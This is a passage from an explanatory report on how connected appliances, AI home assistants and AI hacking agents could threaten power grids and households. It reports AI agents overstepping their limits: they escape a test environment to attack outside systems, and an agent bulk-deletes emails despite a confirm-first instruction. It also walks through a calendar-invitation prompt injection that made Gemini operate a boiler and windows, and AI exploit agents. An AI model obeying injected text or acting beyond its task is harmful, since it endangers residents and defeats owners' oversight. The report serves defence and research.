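Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues (2025) chose not to simulate such a well-informed attacker in *MaDIoT 3.0*. They call the assumption "a strong hypothesis" because grid operators usually protect the necessary information. Shekari and colleagues think an outsider could get enough of it. This is now the main point of dispute, and none of these studies tests what an outsider could learn about a working grid.

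To simulate the less informed attacker, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues switched on 500,000 appliances of 3 kilowatts each in a simplified model of the European grid with about 15,600 MW of demand. They counted an attack as a success if even one protection operated. Between 0% and 12.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how they distributed the appliances. The worst of these attacks left demand only 1.2% below its starting level.

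Rooftop solar made the modelled grid harder to disrupt, mainly because it raised the voltage. But when the attacker also switched off all the solar panels, for a total change of about 2,000 MW, 39% of attacks succeeded. The worst attack cut off 15% of demand.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana found a lower threshold using a model of the British grid that its operator publishes. Without batteries, a sudden 900 MW rise in demand lowered the frequency to just below 49.5 Hz, the legal limit. A rise of 1,027 MW lowered it to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts. The larger rise is only about 2.6% of demand, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues, who found no effect at 1% and load shedding at 10%. The model dates from a 2013 planning document, so the exact figures may not apply to today's grid.

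Myrén and colleagues conclude that Sweden's flexible equipment, such as large batteries and heat pumps, could already be enough to disrupt the grid nationally. They cite an estimate of 1,747 MW of flexible capacity for 2025. Their conclusion is doubtful, because an attacker would need to control about 80% of that capacity just to match a 1,400 MW loss that Sweden's grid withstood in 2011. Their warning is more plausible for 2030, when the same estimate reaches 8,000 MW.

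The continental European grid is harder to disturb because it is so large. Stoll and colleagues use multipliers from an older study to estimate that a sudden change of 6,900 to 12,100 MW would lower the frequency by 1 Hz and trigger load shedding. That is 4.6 to 8 million space heaters, or one to two million car chargers if each contributes 6.8 kW. Stoll and colleagues describe these thresholds as indicative.

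| Study | Demand on the modelled grid | Sudden rise | Equivalent in 1.5 kW heaters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, test grid | 315 MW | about 90 MW | 60,000 | Every generator disconnected |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland | 21,000 MW | 210 MW | 140,000 | 86% of demand lost its supply |
| Huang and colleagues | 82,000 MW | 8,227 MW | 5.5 million | Load shedding of 5%, no collapse |
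| Shekari and colleagues | 6,100 MW | 450 MW | 300,000 | Collapse possible if the attacker is well informed |
| Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues | 15,600 MW | 1,500 MW | 1 million | A protection operated in 0% to 12.5% of attacks |
| Maksud and Lakshminarayana, no batteries | 40,000 MW | 1,027 MW | 685,000 | Load shedding began |

The studies that predict a collapse from a small number of appliances model small grids, omit protections or assume a well-informed attacker. For an attacker with several hundred thousand heaters and no special knowledge, the evidence favours Huang and colleagues' conclusion. The question is much less settled for an attacker with a few million appliances or accurate information about the grid.

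Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 solar power devices that anyone could reach over the internet, at least 11,826 of them with known vulnerabilities. In their model of the Hawaiian island of Oahu, misusing 41 MW of solar generation could, in the worst case, push voltages more than 10% below normal at almost half of the connection points. Solar equipment can disturb the voltage in ways that heaters can't, so an attacker needs far fewer devices, which makes heaters look like a rather inefficient way to attack a grid.

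No blackout on record seems to have been traced to demand manipulation. Soltan and colleagues reviewed several large blackouts and note that none resulted from an attack. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later, but Huang and colleagues explain that they did it through the electricity companies' own control systems. The attackers in Poland in December 2025 also targeted energy equipment, including renewable sites, not household appliances.

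### What would AI add?

An AI system would mainly help an attacker by giving them control of more appliances. It can't make a heater draw more power, and it can't reduce a grid's inertia or reserves. The simulations assume the attacker already controls the appliances, so they provide little evidence of how hard it is to gain that control. If AI made it easy to break into many brands at once, the larger numbers in the table would become more realistic.

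AI can also do the tedious work of sorting through large amounts of data. In defensive research, Raymaker and colleagues used a language model to label 166,000 internet records that might belong to solar equipment, then trained a faster program on those labels to sort 1.8 million more. In a small sample, the best language model found 97% of the relevant devices, but about 40% of its selections were wrong, so the team had to refine the labels.

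A capable model might supply some of the engineering skill that the attacker in *MaDIoT 2.0* needs. It would still need accurate data about the grid, which skill can only partly replace. Trial and error is also risky because, as Shekari and colleagues point out, after many failed attempts customers might report faulty appliances or the electricity company might notice the pattern.

AI could cause a similar problem without an attacker. If a million homes used the same AI assistant to turn on the heating as soon as a cheap electricity rate began, together they could add 1,500 MW of demand in a few seconds, even though each home's assistant was doing what its owner wanted. British officials call this risk "herding". It is easier to prevent than a deliberate attack, because nobody is trying to get around the safeguards.

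### Randomised delays

The simplest safeguard is to make each appliance wait a random time before it responds to a remote signal. If 600,000 space heaters start at random moments over ten minutes, demand rises by about 1.5 MW per second instead of jumping by 900 MW at once. Ordinary reserves can keep up with a change that slow.

Even a short delay in switching slows the fall in frequency. Maksud and Lakshminarayana compared a single jump of 1,541 MW with the same increase in three steps over five seconds, using a model of the British grid that included 500 MW of batteries. The frequency fell to the load-shedding limit in 28 seconds after the single jump and in 85 seconds with the stepped increase. When they applied a smaller increase of 881 MW in steps, the frequency stayed within the normal range. The final demand was the same with or without the steps, so the delay only gave other reserves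 more time to respond.

The UK government's plans for "energy smart appliances" would legally require car chargers, home batteries and certain electric heating appliances to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes where there is a risk of many switching at once. These appliances would also have to meet parts of a European cybersecurity standard, ETSI EN 303 645. The government published draft regulations in 2026 that include both requirements.

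The delay works only if an attacker can't change it, and an intruder who replaces the firmware could remove it. According to a UK government impact assessment, the appliance must also let its user override the delay, which makes sense for someone who is cold and wants heat now. But if the override works through the phone app, anyone with the user's password could use it too, so a button on the appliance would be much safer.

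### Rules for companies that control many appliances

An attacker doesn't need to break into millions of appliances separately if one company can already switch them all. Britain therefore plans to license companies that control electrical load, for example by adjusting when customers' cars charge. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* consultation proposes making it an offence to carry out certain kinds of load control without a licence. These companies would also have to meet cybersecurity requirements. The government planned to put the regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, says in its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* consultation that it expects them to take effect by March 2027. Companies would then have a transition period before they need a licence.

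It's less clear how well this would cover an ordinary heater maker. The maker's cloud may only pass on customers' commands, without offering any service to the electricity market, but an intruder in that cloud could still switch a large number of heaters.

In either case, it would help if the maker limited how many heaters its cloud can switch per minute and enforced the limit on a separate system, so that an intruder would have to break into both. The maker could also divide customers among several systems with different passwords and keys. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) applies this kind of separation to car chargers. The maker could also program the heaters not to switch on and off repeatedly within a short time, which would reduce wear on the relay too.

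Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from delaying commands. Stoll and colleagues showed in a laboratory that someone on the network between a German energy company and its customers' equipment could hold back an encrypted command for almost 48 hours, without reading or altering it, and the equipment would still obey it. One remedy is for equipment to check the age of each command and reject old ones.

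Grid operators can also raise the amount of sudden demand needed to trigger load shedding. In the British model, adding 500 MW of batteries raised it from 1,027 MW to 1,541 MW. Batteries also protect against power station failures, so they're worth having even if nobody attempts demand manipulation.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest that such thresholds could help governments decide which companies to regulate. In their model without batteries, a single company would need about 685,000 heaters to reach the threshold. Five brands with 150,000 heaters each would exceed it together, and they might all rent the same cloud service from a supplier like Tuya. A rule that counts each brand's heaters separately would not cover any of them.

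## What can go wrong when a household gives an AI assistant control?

An AI assistant with permission to control the heating, lights and locks can do harm without breaking into anything. It might send a wrong command by mistake, or because text written by a stranger misled it.

### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, so ordinary software has to connect it to the house. The software gives the model the owner's request, along with a list of devices and the operations each one accepts. The model replies in a fixed format, usually a device, an operation and a value, and the software turns the reply into a command. If the owner wants the bedroom a bit warmer, the model might look up the current setting of 19 degrees and reply with the bedroom heater and the value 21.

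*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small home test of a one-billion-parameter model. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When he asked it to dim the hall light to about a third, it correctly wrote 33. When he asked for a garage light, which wasn't on the list, it wrote a command to switch that light on. He hadn't connected the model to any real lights, so nothing happened. Six prompts to one tiny model are little evidence of how common such errors are. The model could issue the garage command because the list was only part of its prompt, and no other software checked the reply against it.

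### Mistakes without an attacker

Researchers have measured such errors with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on requests for devices or functions that a home doesn't have. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also includes requests that a simulated home can't fulfil for other reasons, such as a device already running at full power. *SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that something in a home is unsafe or faulty.

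| Task | Model | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a simple command | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | *SMH-Bench* |
| Handle an ambiguous request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | *SMH-Bench* |
| Set up a timed or triggered action | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | *SMH-Bench* |
| Recognise that an explicit command is impossible | GPT-5.1 | 92% | Seo and colleagues |
| Recognise that an implied request is impossible | GPT-5.1 | 50% | Seo and colleagues |
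| Reject one command for a missing device or function | GPT-4o | 79% | Li and colleagues |
| Reject several such commands in one request | GPT-4o | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| Spot a problem from the current state of the home | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | Zou and colleagues |
| Spot a problem from a sequence of events | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | Zou and colleagues |

The tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, and newer models would probably do better. But even a 6% failure rate on simple commands would mean about one mistake a day in a household that gives 20 commands a day. Most mistakes would be trivial, such as setting a lamp to the wrong brightness, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for a front-door lock.

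The 0% in the table makes the model look worse than it was, because Li and colleagues counted a request as a success only if the model handled every part of it correctly. GPT-4o succeeded on 62% of these requests when its prompt included four worked examples. Seo and colleagues describe a more worrying error. When they asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, it turned on the one in the living room. A check for missing devices would not catch this, because the living-room heat pump was real and the command was valid.

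Models make fewer errors on ambiguous requests when they can check the home's devices first. On ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 61% of the time when it had only a summary of the home, and 91% when it could query devices and act step by step. Models do much worse when a vague request can't be satisfied. For example, if someone complains of the cold when the heater is already at full power, the assistant should say that it is, but GPT-5.1 failed on requests like this half the time.

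Scheduled commands are the weakest point for home control. If a command meant to run immediately fails, the software can return an error and the model can try again. In Seo and colleagues' simulator, the model receives confirmation that a scheduled command has been stored, but no error if it later fails. They modelled this on real smart-home platforms. This is a problem for heating because a scheduled command may well run while the owner is asleep or away.

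A household can't rely on the assistant to detect a dangerous situation either. Zou and colleagues tested problems such as a heater and an air conditioner running together, and a lock left open while the owner is out. Even when a model detected a problem, it often gave the wrong cause.

Makers also have reasons to choose weaker models. In tests by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds to carry out an explicit command, compared with 23 seconds for GPT-4.1. Few people will wait that long for a light to turn on. A small model that runs inside the home doesn't send household data to a cloud service, but it tends to make more mistakes. *AdaHome* (2026), a system built around such models, got 86.7% of 30 direct commands right.

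### Instructions from a stranger

The assistant's software gives the model the maker's rules, the owner's request and whatever the assistant has looked up, all as text. Training can teach a model to give the owner's words more weight, but the model can still fail to do so. Older home automation doesn't have this problem. A simple rule that turns on the heating before a calendar event only compares two times, so it will never carry out instructions in the event's title.

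Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". Roughly, this means the agent gives outside text the authority that belongs to the person it works for. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some differently, but the best-known attack on a home assistant fits the description well.

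In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used prompt injection against assistants powered by Gemini, Google's language model. The paper covers 14 scenarios, including spam, stolen emails and control of home appliances. They presented the work at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, according to Gizmodo's *Get Ready, the AI Hacks Are Coming*.

In the home scenarios, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation. After the victim thanked it for the answer, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation. The victim hadn't asked for anything to do with the house. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the victim's calendar settings let the invitation through.

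Google had already taken some precautions against this. Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services, and only a coordinating model can start them. But that model reads what each agent returns, so the stranger's text reached the one part of the system that could pass a command to the home agent.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each of the 14 scenarios by its possible damage and by how easy the attack would be. They rated four as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. Ten, or 71%, were high or worse, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 73%. They rated turning on the boiler as a high risk and opening the windows as a critical one.

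These ratings make the physical danger sound greater than it was. None of the 14 scenarios got the top safety score, which means a threat to life. Opening the windows counted as critical because someone could photograph the resident through them. Its safety score was one level lower, because of the risk of burglary. The researchers considered the boiler's effect on the victim's surroundings negligible. The same method could be far more dangerous if someone used it to turn up the bedroom heater of a person who can't get out of bed.

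The likelihood scores reflect the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker needs and what the victim has to do, not how often the attack works. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that asking about the calendar is not guaranteed to activate the hidden text.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google added defences before the findings were published. These included a filter for malicious instructions, stricter handling of links, and a requirement that users confirm risky operations such as controlling devices. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

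Google reran the original attacks and numerous variations, and concluded that the defences worked. The paper reports no other tests of them. Nassi and colleagues give lower risk ratings for a protected assistant, with the boiler falling from high to low and the windows from critical to medium. But they didn't repeat the attacks, and the ratings are their estimates of what their own proposed defences would achieve. The original invitations probably no longer work, but a skilled attacker might still find new wording that does.

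### One agent for email, money and the home

The attack reached the boiler because one assistant handled both the calendar and the home. Personal agents can have access to much more. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and is most useful when it has access to email, calendar, files and chat apps. If the owner also connects payment and home accounts, anyone who can get a message into the inbox may be able to influence the heating.

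Keeping the heater's password from an AI agent may not help much if the agent can read the household's email. Many online services let people reset a password by email, so the agent could get into the heater account anyway. The calendar may also show when the house will be empty, or messages may show that an elderly relative is staying in the small bedroom. With a payment account, the agent could buy equipment or pay someone to act for it.

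Putting all these accounts in one place also makes a leak more serious. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. A stranger could use a badly configured page to read every password and key the agent used. If the heater's password was among them, the stranger could log in to the heater's account directly, without going through the agent.

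The programmer Simon Willison warns that an agent is open to data theft if it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who wants to cause physical harm by turning on a heater needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and controls the heater, because the agent doesn't have to send anything out of the house.

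### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a list of permitted actions that software outside the model enforces. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models works this way, giving a model access only to the devices that the owner has exposed to it. A check like this would have stopped Saxton's garage-light command even if he had connected the model to his lights.

The drawback is that the assistant can't help with anything off the list. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agents a broader interface, but those agents also had to deal with failed automations and power cuts. Most households could manage without the broader interface. They could also leave the locks and the oven off the list, and lose only the convenience of operating them through the assistant.

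A list doesn't help when the agent sends a bad setting to a permitted device, but a temperature limit can. Suppose the owner asks for 21°C in the bedroom, where it is already 21°C, and the agent sends the number 70. That would be right in Fahrenheit, but this heater uses Celsius. If the heater accepts the number, its thermostat will never reach the target and the heating element will stay on. Take the well-insulated room from the earlier calculation, with a 1,500-watt heater on a 5°C night. After eight hours the temperature would be

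$$35 - 14\,e^{-1.44} \approx 31.7\,^{\circ}\text{C},$$

and still rising towards 35°C. That could be dangerous for a baby.

Now suppose the maker has built the heater to reject any setting above 24°C. The command fails, the setting stays at 21°C, and the baby sleeps in a room at a normal temperature. Keeping the room at 21°C takes an average of 800 watts, so the heater is on just over half the time. The error message also gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Seo and colleagues found that over 40% of successful direct-control tasks included a recovery from an invalid command.

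The limit works just as well against a malicious instruction. A stranger could get the agent to set the heater no higher than 24°C, which the room would reach in about 80 minutes and then hold. The limit should be built into the heater itself, so that it also covers commands from the phone app and the maker's cloud. The drawback is that someone who wants 26°C has to walk over to the heater and change the limit with a button.

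Even with a maximum temperature, the heater could run at full power for those 80 minutes with bedding against it, so it still needs a thermal cut-out. The agent could also turn the heating off on a freezing night. A minimum setting would prevent that, but the owner couldn't then remotely switch the heater off completely.

Rules that combine several conditions are easy to get wrong. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), a study of how to test smart homes for safety problems, gives one rule in words and in symbols. The worded version says the heater should be off when the room is above a certain temperature and nobody is at home, but the symbolic version says it should be off if either condition is true. Under the worded version, the heater could keep running in an overheated room while someone slept there.

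A heater can be kept within a safe temperature range, but unlocking a door has no similar limit, so it makes more sense to ask the owner first. People who approve 20 harmless requests a day will soon stop reading them, so it's better to save confirmation for a few actions, such as unlocking doors, opening windows or turning on a heater in an empty room. Each request should come from the software that controls the device and show the exact command, since the model's description of it could be wrong.

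Telling an agent to ask before acting does not guarantee that it will. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and no separate software blocked deletions she hadn't approved.

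Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, which is less of a nuisance because the owner can ignore it when the action is fine. But a countdown is little use at night, when nobody is watching the screen, and the researchers recommend it only as a last resort.

The remaining defence is to keep untrusted text away from commands, for example by having the model judge which words come from its owner. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 short recordings that included television speech, text on screens and overheard conversations. The assistant should have done nothing in 14 of them, and each of the nine model set-ups wrongly acted in zero to four of these. But eight of the nine failed to act in any of the three cases that required it, and all nine missed a real fall. The test was very small, but it shows that a cautious assistant can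 easily become useless.

It's safer for software to enforce the separation. Once the assistant has read an email or invitation, the software can block it from operating any device until the owner approves the action. Nassi and colleagues also propose working out what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and checking with the owner if the results differ. This should catch the boiler attack, because without the invitation Gemini would have had no reason to turn the boiler on. However, the comparison takes more computing and makes the owner wait longer.

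Both methods interfere with some useful requests, such as warming the spare room before the guests in the calendar arrive. The owner would have to approve the command even though they had asked for it. For a routine job like this, the software could pass on only the visit's start time and leave out the title and description. The start time is enough to schedule the heating, and a stranger can't hide instructions in it.

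## Can AI systems break into connected devices?

An AI system might also break into a heater that no household assistant controls. In tests, AI agents have exploited known flaws in device software within minutes and found new flaws that human experts had missed. But in most of the tests on devices, the agent started out already on the device's network. There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI system physically hurting someone by breaking into a household appliance.

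### The usual weaknesses

Intruders mostly get into connected devices through a few well-known weaknesses. One is the factory-set default password, which may be the same on every unit of a model. Separate passwords cost a little more, because the factory has to generate and store each one and print it on a label. Owners rarely change a password they never type, and sometimes they can't, because the maker has written it permanently into the firmware. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) notes that such passwords are often public or easy to extract.

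Another weakness is a service exposed to the internet. A service is a program that waits for other computers to connect, such as the settings page of a camera. Developers turn on remote login while they build a device, and some makers leave it on because it helps their support staff. A home router normally blocks outside connections to these services. But some devices send the router a request to allow them, so that the owner can watch a camera from work, for example, and many routers accept the request without notifying the owner.

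Outdated components stay in use because few makers write all their own firmware. A heater company might buy a Wi-Fi module whose supplier uses networking code from a third company. When someone finds a flaw in that code, the fix has to pass through all three companies, and each may have to test its product again. The heater company has already sold the heater, so it gains little from this work.

A device should also use a digital signature to check that an update comes from its maker. Without that check, it may install altered firmware from anyone who can reach its update system. Some makers skip signatures because they would have to protect a secret key for as long as they support the product, and if they lost it, they might be unable to send any updates. Signature checks can also stop owners from installing replacement firmware such as Tasmota.

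Flaws in the maker's cloud last partly because outsiders have little chance to find them. A researcher can buy a heater and take it apart, but attacking a company's servers without permission is usually illegal. Also, if older heaters can only log in by an insecure method, the maker has to keep accepting that method or cut those customers off. Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIoTh* that a compromised server can give an attacker indirect access to the devices that depend on it.

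### Mirai

In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over roughly 600,000 devices by guessing default passwords. It tried internet addresses at random, and when a device offered a remote login, it tried about sixty common username and password combinations. Each captured device then searched for more. The attack involved no AI and needed no newly discovered vulnerability.

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic. An attack in October 2016 hit Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Three men later pleaded guilty in the United States to creating Mirai, but by then its code was public and other people had already built their own versions.

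Restarting an infected device removed Mirai because the malware was stored only in working memory. But the device could be reinfected within minutes unless the owner changed the password, which was impossible on some devices.

Attackers still rely on guessing passwords. BetaNews' *Industrial routers on the front line of attacks* describes a 90-day study in which the security firm Forescout put decoy industrial devices online. Password guessing made up 72% of the attack requests the decoys received. AI adds little against a device with a default password, because a very simple program can already break in, but it matters more for devices that can't be broken into by guessing.

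### Finding a flaw and using it

Finding a possible flaw in a device, confirming it, and exploiting it differ greatly in difficulty, but claims about AI and hacking often treat them as one task. Suppose an AI agent reads a heater's firmware and notices a possible flaw: the heater never checks the length of incoming messages. To confirm the flaw, the agent has to show that a stranger's message can reach that part of the program and make it misbehave. Crashing the heater might be enough to show this. Writing an exploit that gives the stranger control of the heater is usually much harder.

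It also matters whether anyone has found the flaw before. If so, the agent may find a public description of it or even a ready-made exploit, but the maker may have released an update that fixes it. If the flaw is new, the agent has to find it and work out how to exploit it without that help, but there is no update that fixes it yet.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 50,000 sources to rate AI systems separately on finding, confirming and patching software flaws. It counts a system as capable only if most of its results are correct. By October 2025, AI agents had met that standard on all three tasks in real software without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws at a similar level.

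The review covers software in general. An agent can read an open-source program's code and restart it as often as needed, but someone attacking a heater usually has only its compiled firmware, and a failed attempt may break the device. Tests on devices and their firmware are therefore better evidence about appliances.

### Tests on devices and firmware

VEXAIoT, from July 2026, is a pair of AI agents that attack devices over a network. One looks for known flaws and plans the attacks, and the other carries them out. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FirmHive, a system of agents that searches firmware files for flaws without attacking a device. ALIoTh, from November 2026, is a design for a team of agents that would test a whole smart home.

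Forescout ran a narrower test on a real industrial controller, a small computer that operates machinery. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one model of controller, and they used Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar one.

| Test | Task | Target | Result | Human help | Comparison with older tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEXAIoT | Exploit known flaws | Virtual machines built to be vulnerable | 247 of 260 attempts succeeded (95%) | A person supplied the target's address | None |
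| FirmHive | Find and confirm possible flaws | Real firmware, without the devices | 1,802 alerts; 71% of a sample of 200 were real flaws | A short written instruction | Two older tools produced 1,109 and 644 alerts |
| Forescout's test | Adapt an exploit for a known flaw | A real industrial controller | Succeeded, but a later step destroyed the controller | Extensive | None |
| ALIoTh | Find and exploit known flaws | A camera, a smart plug and a gateway | No results yet | The client lists every device; a person handles high-impact steps | None |

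Most of the attempts behind VEXAIoT's 95% success rate were against IoTGoat, practice firmware that its creators deliberately filled with flaws, so the figure is not the chance of breaking into a real appliance. The agents looked up matching exploits in a public database. The exercise was also probably in the model's training data, since in one published output it names IoTGoat and states from memory which kind of flaw the exercise is about.

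The agents carried out ten different attacks in about eight and a half minutes when they ran them one after another, and in less than four minutes when they ran some at the same time. A person with the same database could probably have carried out most of these attacks, but not against thousands of devices a day.

Seven of the 13 failures happened because the model, GPT-5.1, refused to help. An attacker could avoid this by training an open-weight model not to refuse, so the refusals are a weak safeguard.

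FirmHive's task was more realistic because it examined firmware that real companies had shipped. Its lead over the older tools is smaller when they are compared on the same types of flaw. On the two types that Mango, the better of those tools, looks for, FirmHive produced 9% more alerts than Mango (1,206 against 1,109). The rest of its lead came from types of flaw that Mango doesn't cover, including weaknesses in the devices' web pages. This wider coverage is still useful to an attacker, who can use any type of flaw that works.

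To check FirmHive's accuracy, Zhang, Chen and their co-authors reviewed 200 of its alerts by hand and confirmed 142. They also reviewed 100 findings that FirmHive had labelled false alarms and found that 26 were real. A full search took an average of 2.3 hours per firmware image. FirmHive ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that is now more than a year old. Several other models were about as accurate in a smaller trial.

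However, Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as real if someone could exploit it after joining the Wi-Fi network and logging in to the device. Many of the confirmed flaws might therefore be useless to someone without that access. Earlier studies had used the same collection of firmware, so some alerts may have pointed to flaws that were already known.

A separate Forescout study provides better evidence that AI can find new flaws. The company used AI to examine OpenNDS, the program behind the login page on some public Wi-Fi networks, and found four previously unknown flaws, including one that its own experts had missed in an earlier manual analysis. All the models in the study could complete vulnerability research tasks, and half could produce working exploits on their own.

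Claude needed much more help with the industrial controller. It followed false leads, and a researcher had to point it towards the right part of the firmware. The final stage of writing the exploit took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model fees. One of the researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help with "what to exploit and how". Forescout concedes that an expert working alone might have been faster and cheaper.

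The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a program for controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled the controller. A heater that broke this way would probably stay off, so an attacker couldn't use it to overheat a room.

### Newer models

The Forescout test used Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions out of date, so the model's difficulties are a poor guide to what current models can do. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models broke in on every completed run without human help. Unlike IoTGoat, the network had no deliberately planted way in.

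GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still makes it hard to argue that breaking into a reasonably secure system will require a human expert for much longer.

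### How much of this carries over to a home?

A home router blocks most connections that start outside the home network. When the heater contacts its maker's cloud servers, the router records the request and lets the reply through. If a stranger's computer tries to contact the heater, the router finds no matching request and discards the message. This protection is mostly a side effect of letting many devices share one internet address, but it usually stops strangers from reaching the heater.

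The tests on device software largely skipped this obstacle. The VEXAIoT agents started with access to the target's network, ALIoTh will assume the same access, and FirmHive counts a flaw as real even if the attacker needs a password to exploit it. An AI attacking from the internet would first need to get into the home network through something else, such as an infected laptop, an exposed camera or the router. It would then have to break into the heater, unless the heater accepts commands from anything on that network.

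A small heater also differs from the test targets. IoTGoat behaves like a router, with a web page for settings, a database and several other services to attack. The firmware images in FirmHive's tests could contain hundreds of files. The Wi-Fi module in the infrared heater described earlier has one megabyte of storage and probably runs a single program that has few features to attack. Attacking it would be more like attacking Forescout's controller, the target on which the AI needed the most help.

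However, an attacker who solves this problem once may be able to reuse the solution. The flaw in Forescout's test was in networking software that many products contain. The exploit still had to change for each product model, but if 100,000 homes had the same heater, $536 in AI fees would come to about half a cent per heater, which alone would hardly deter a criminal group. That figure leaves out the researcher's time and the cost of getting past each router.

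An attacker who goes through the maker's cloud avoids the router problem because the heater is already connected to that cloud. Someone who steals an owner's password might control every appliance in that home. With a landlord's or installer's account, they might reach dozens of homes, and a staff account with enough permissions could reach every customer.

Zero Energy may therefore be more relevant to heaters than the tests on devices, because it simulates a company's network and heater makers have networks too. An AI that broke into one and reached the systems that send commands or updates wouldn't need to find a flaw in the heater. A well-run maker would monitor those systems and keep them separate from its office computers, whereas nobody was monitoring the network in the AISI test. But many appliance makers are small, and some probably have weaker security than the simulated company.

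### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are combining cheap AI models with software that professionals designed to test their clients' security. One such tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

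The NCSC considers these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but it has seen no new kinds of weakness. In minutes, an AI agent can find a forgotten password that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

Other evidence suggests that attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but they found no noticeable change in the time between disclosure and attack. If attackers were routinely using AI to turn each new disclosure into an exploit, that time should have shortened. The data may be too early to show a change, since the rise that the NCSC describes began only in September.

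The NCSC's findings concern organisations and do not mention household appliances. The NCSC also notes that current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. This is much less reassuring for a home, where nobody is monitoring the network and the heater may keep no log.

The lack of confirmed cases involving appliances is therefore only moderate evidence that such attacks aren't happening. An owner whose heater turned itself up would probably blame a fault, and even an investigator might be unable to tell whether a person or an AI had sent the command. Still, criminals have good reason to prefer other targets, since overheating a stranger's bedroom doesn't bring in money the way stealing data or demanding a ransom does.

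People who want to cause physical disruption often have easier methods than a sophisticated exploit. Forescout points to recent attacks on US water facilities, where attackers disrupted operations through industrial controllers exposed to the internet. Similar mistakes can expose heating systems in buildings, as the attack in Lappeenranta showed.

An AI system could also launch an attack that nobody asked for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four large developers reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

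None of this was aimed at household devices, but it suggests that an AI acting beyond its task would try the easy ways in first. An appliance with a default password is one of the easiest targets. Changing that password protects against a misaligned AI as well as a human attacker.

### The same tools in the maker's hands

A heater maker can use AI to look for flaws before it sells any heaters. It also has an advantage over an attacker because it has the source code, which is much easier to analyse than finished firmware. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (Rumman, Islam and Rahman, 2026) found that a model trained on code for connected devices missed 21% of flaws, while a conventional code-checking tool missed 71%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

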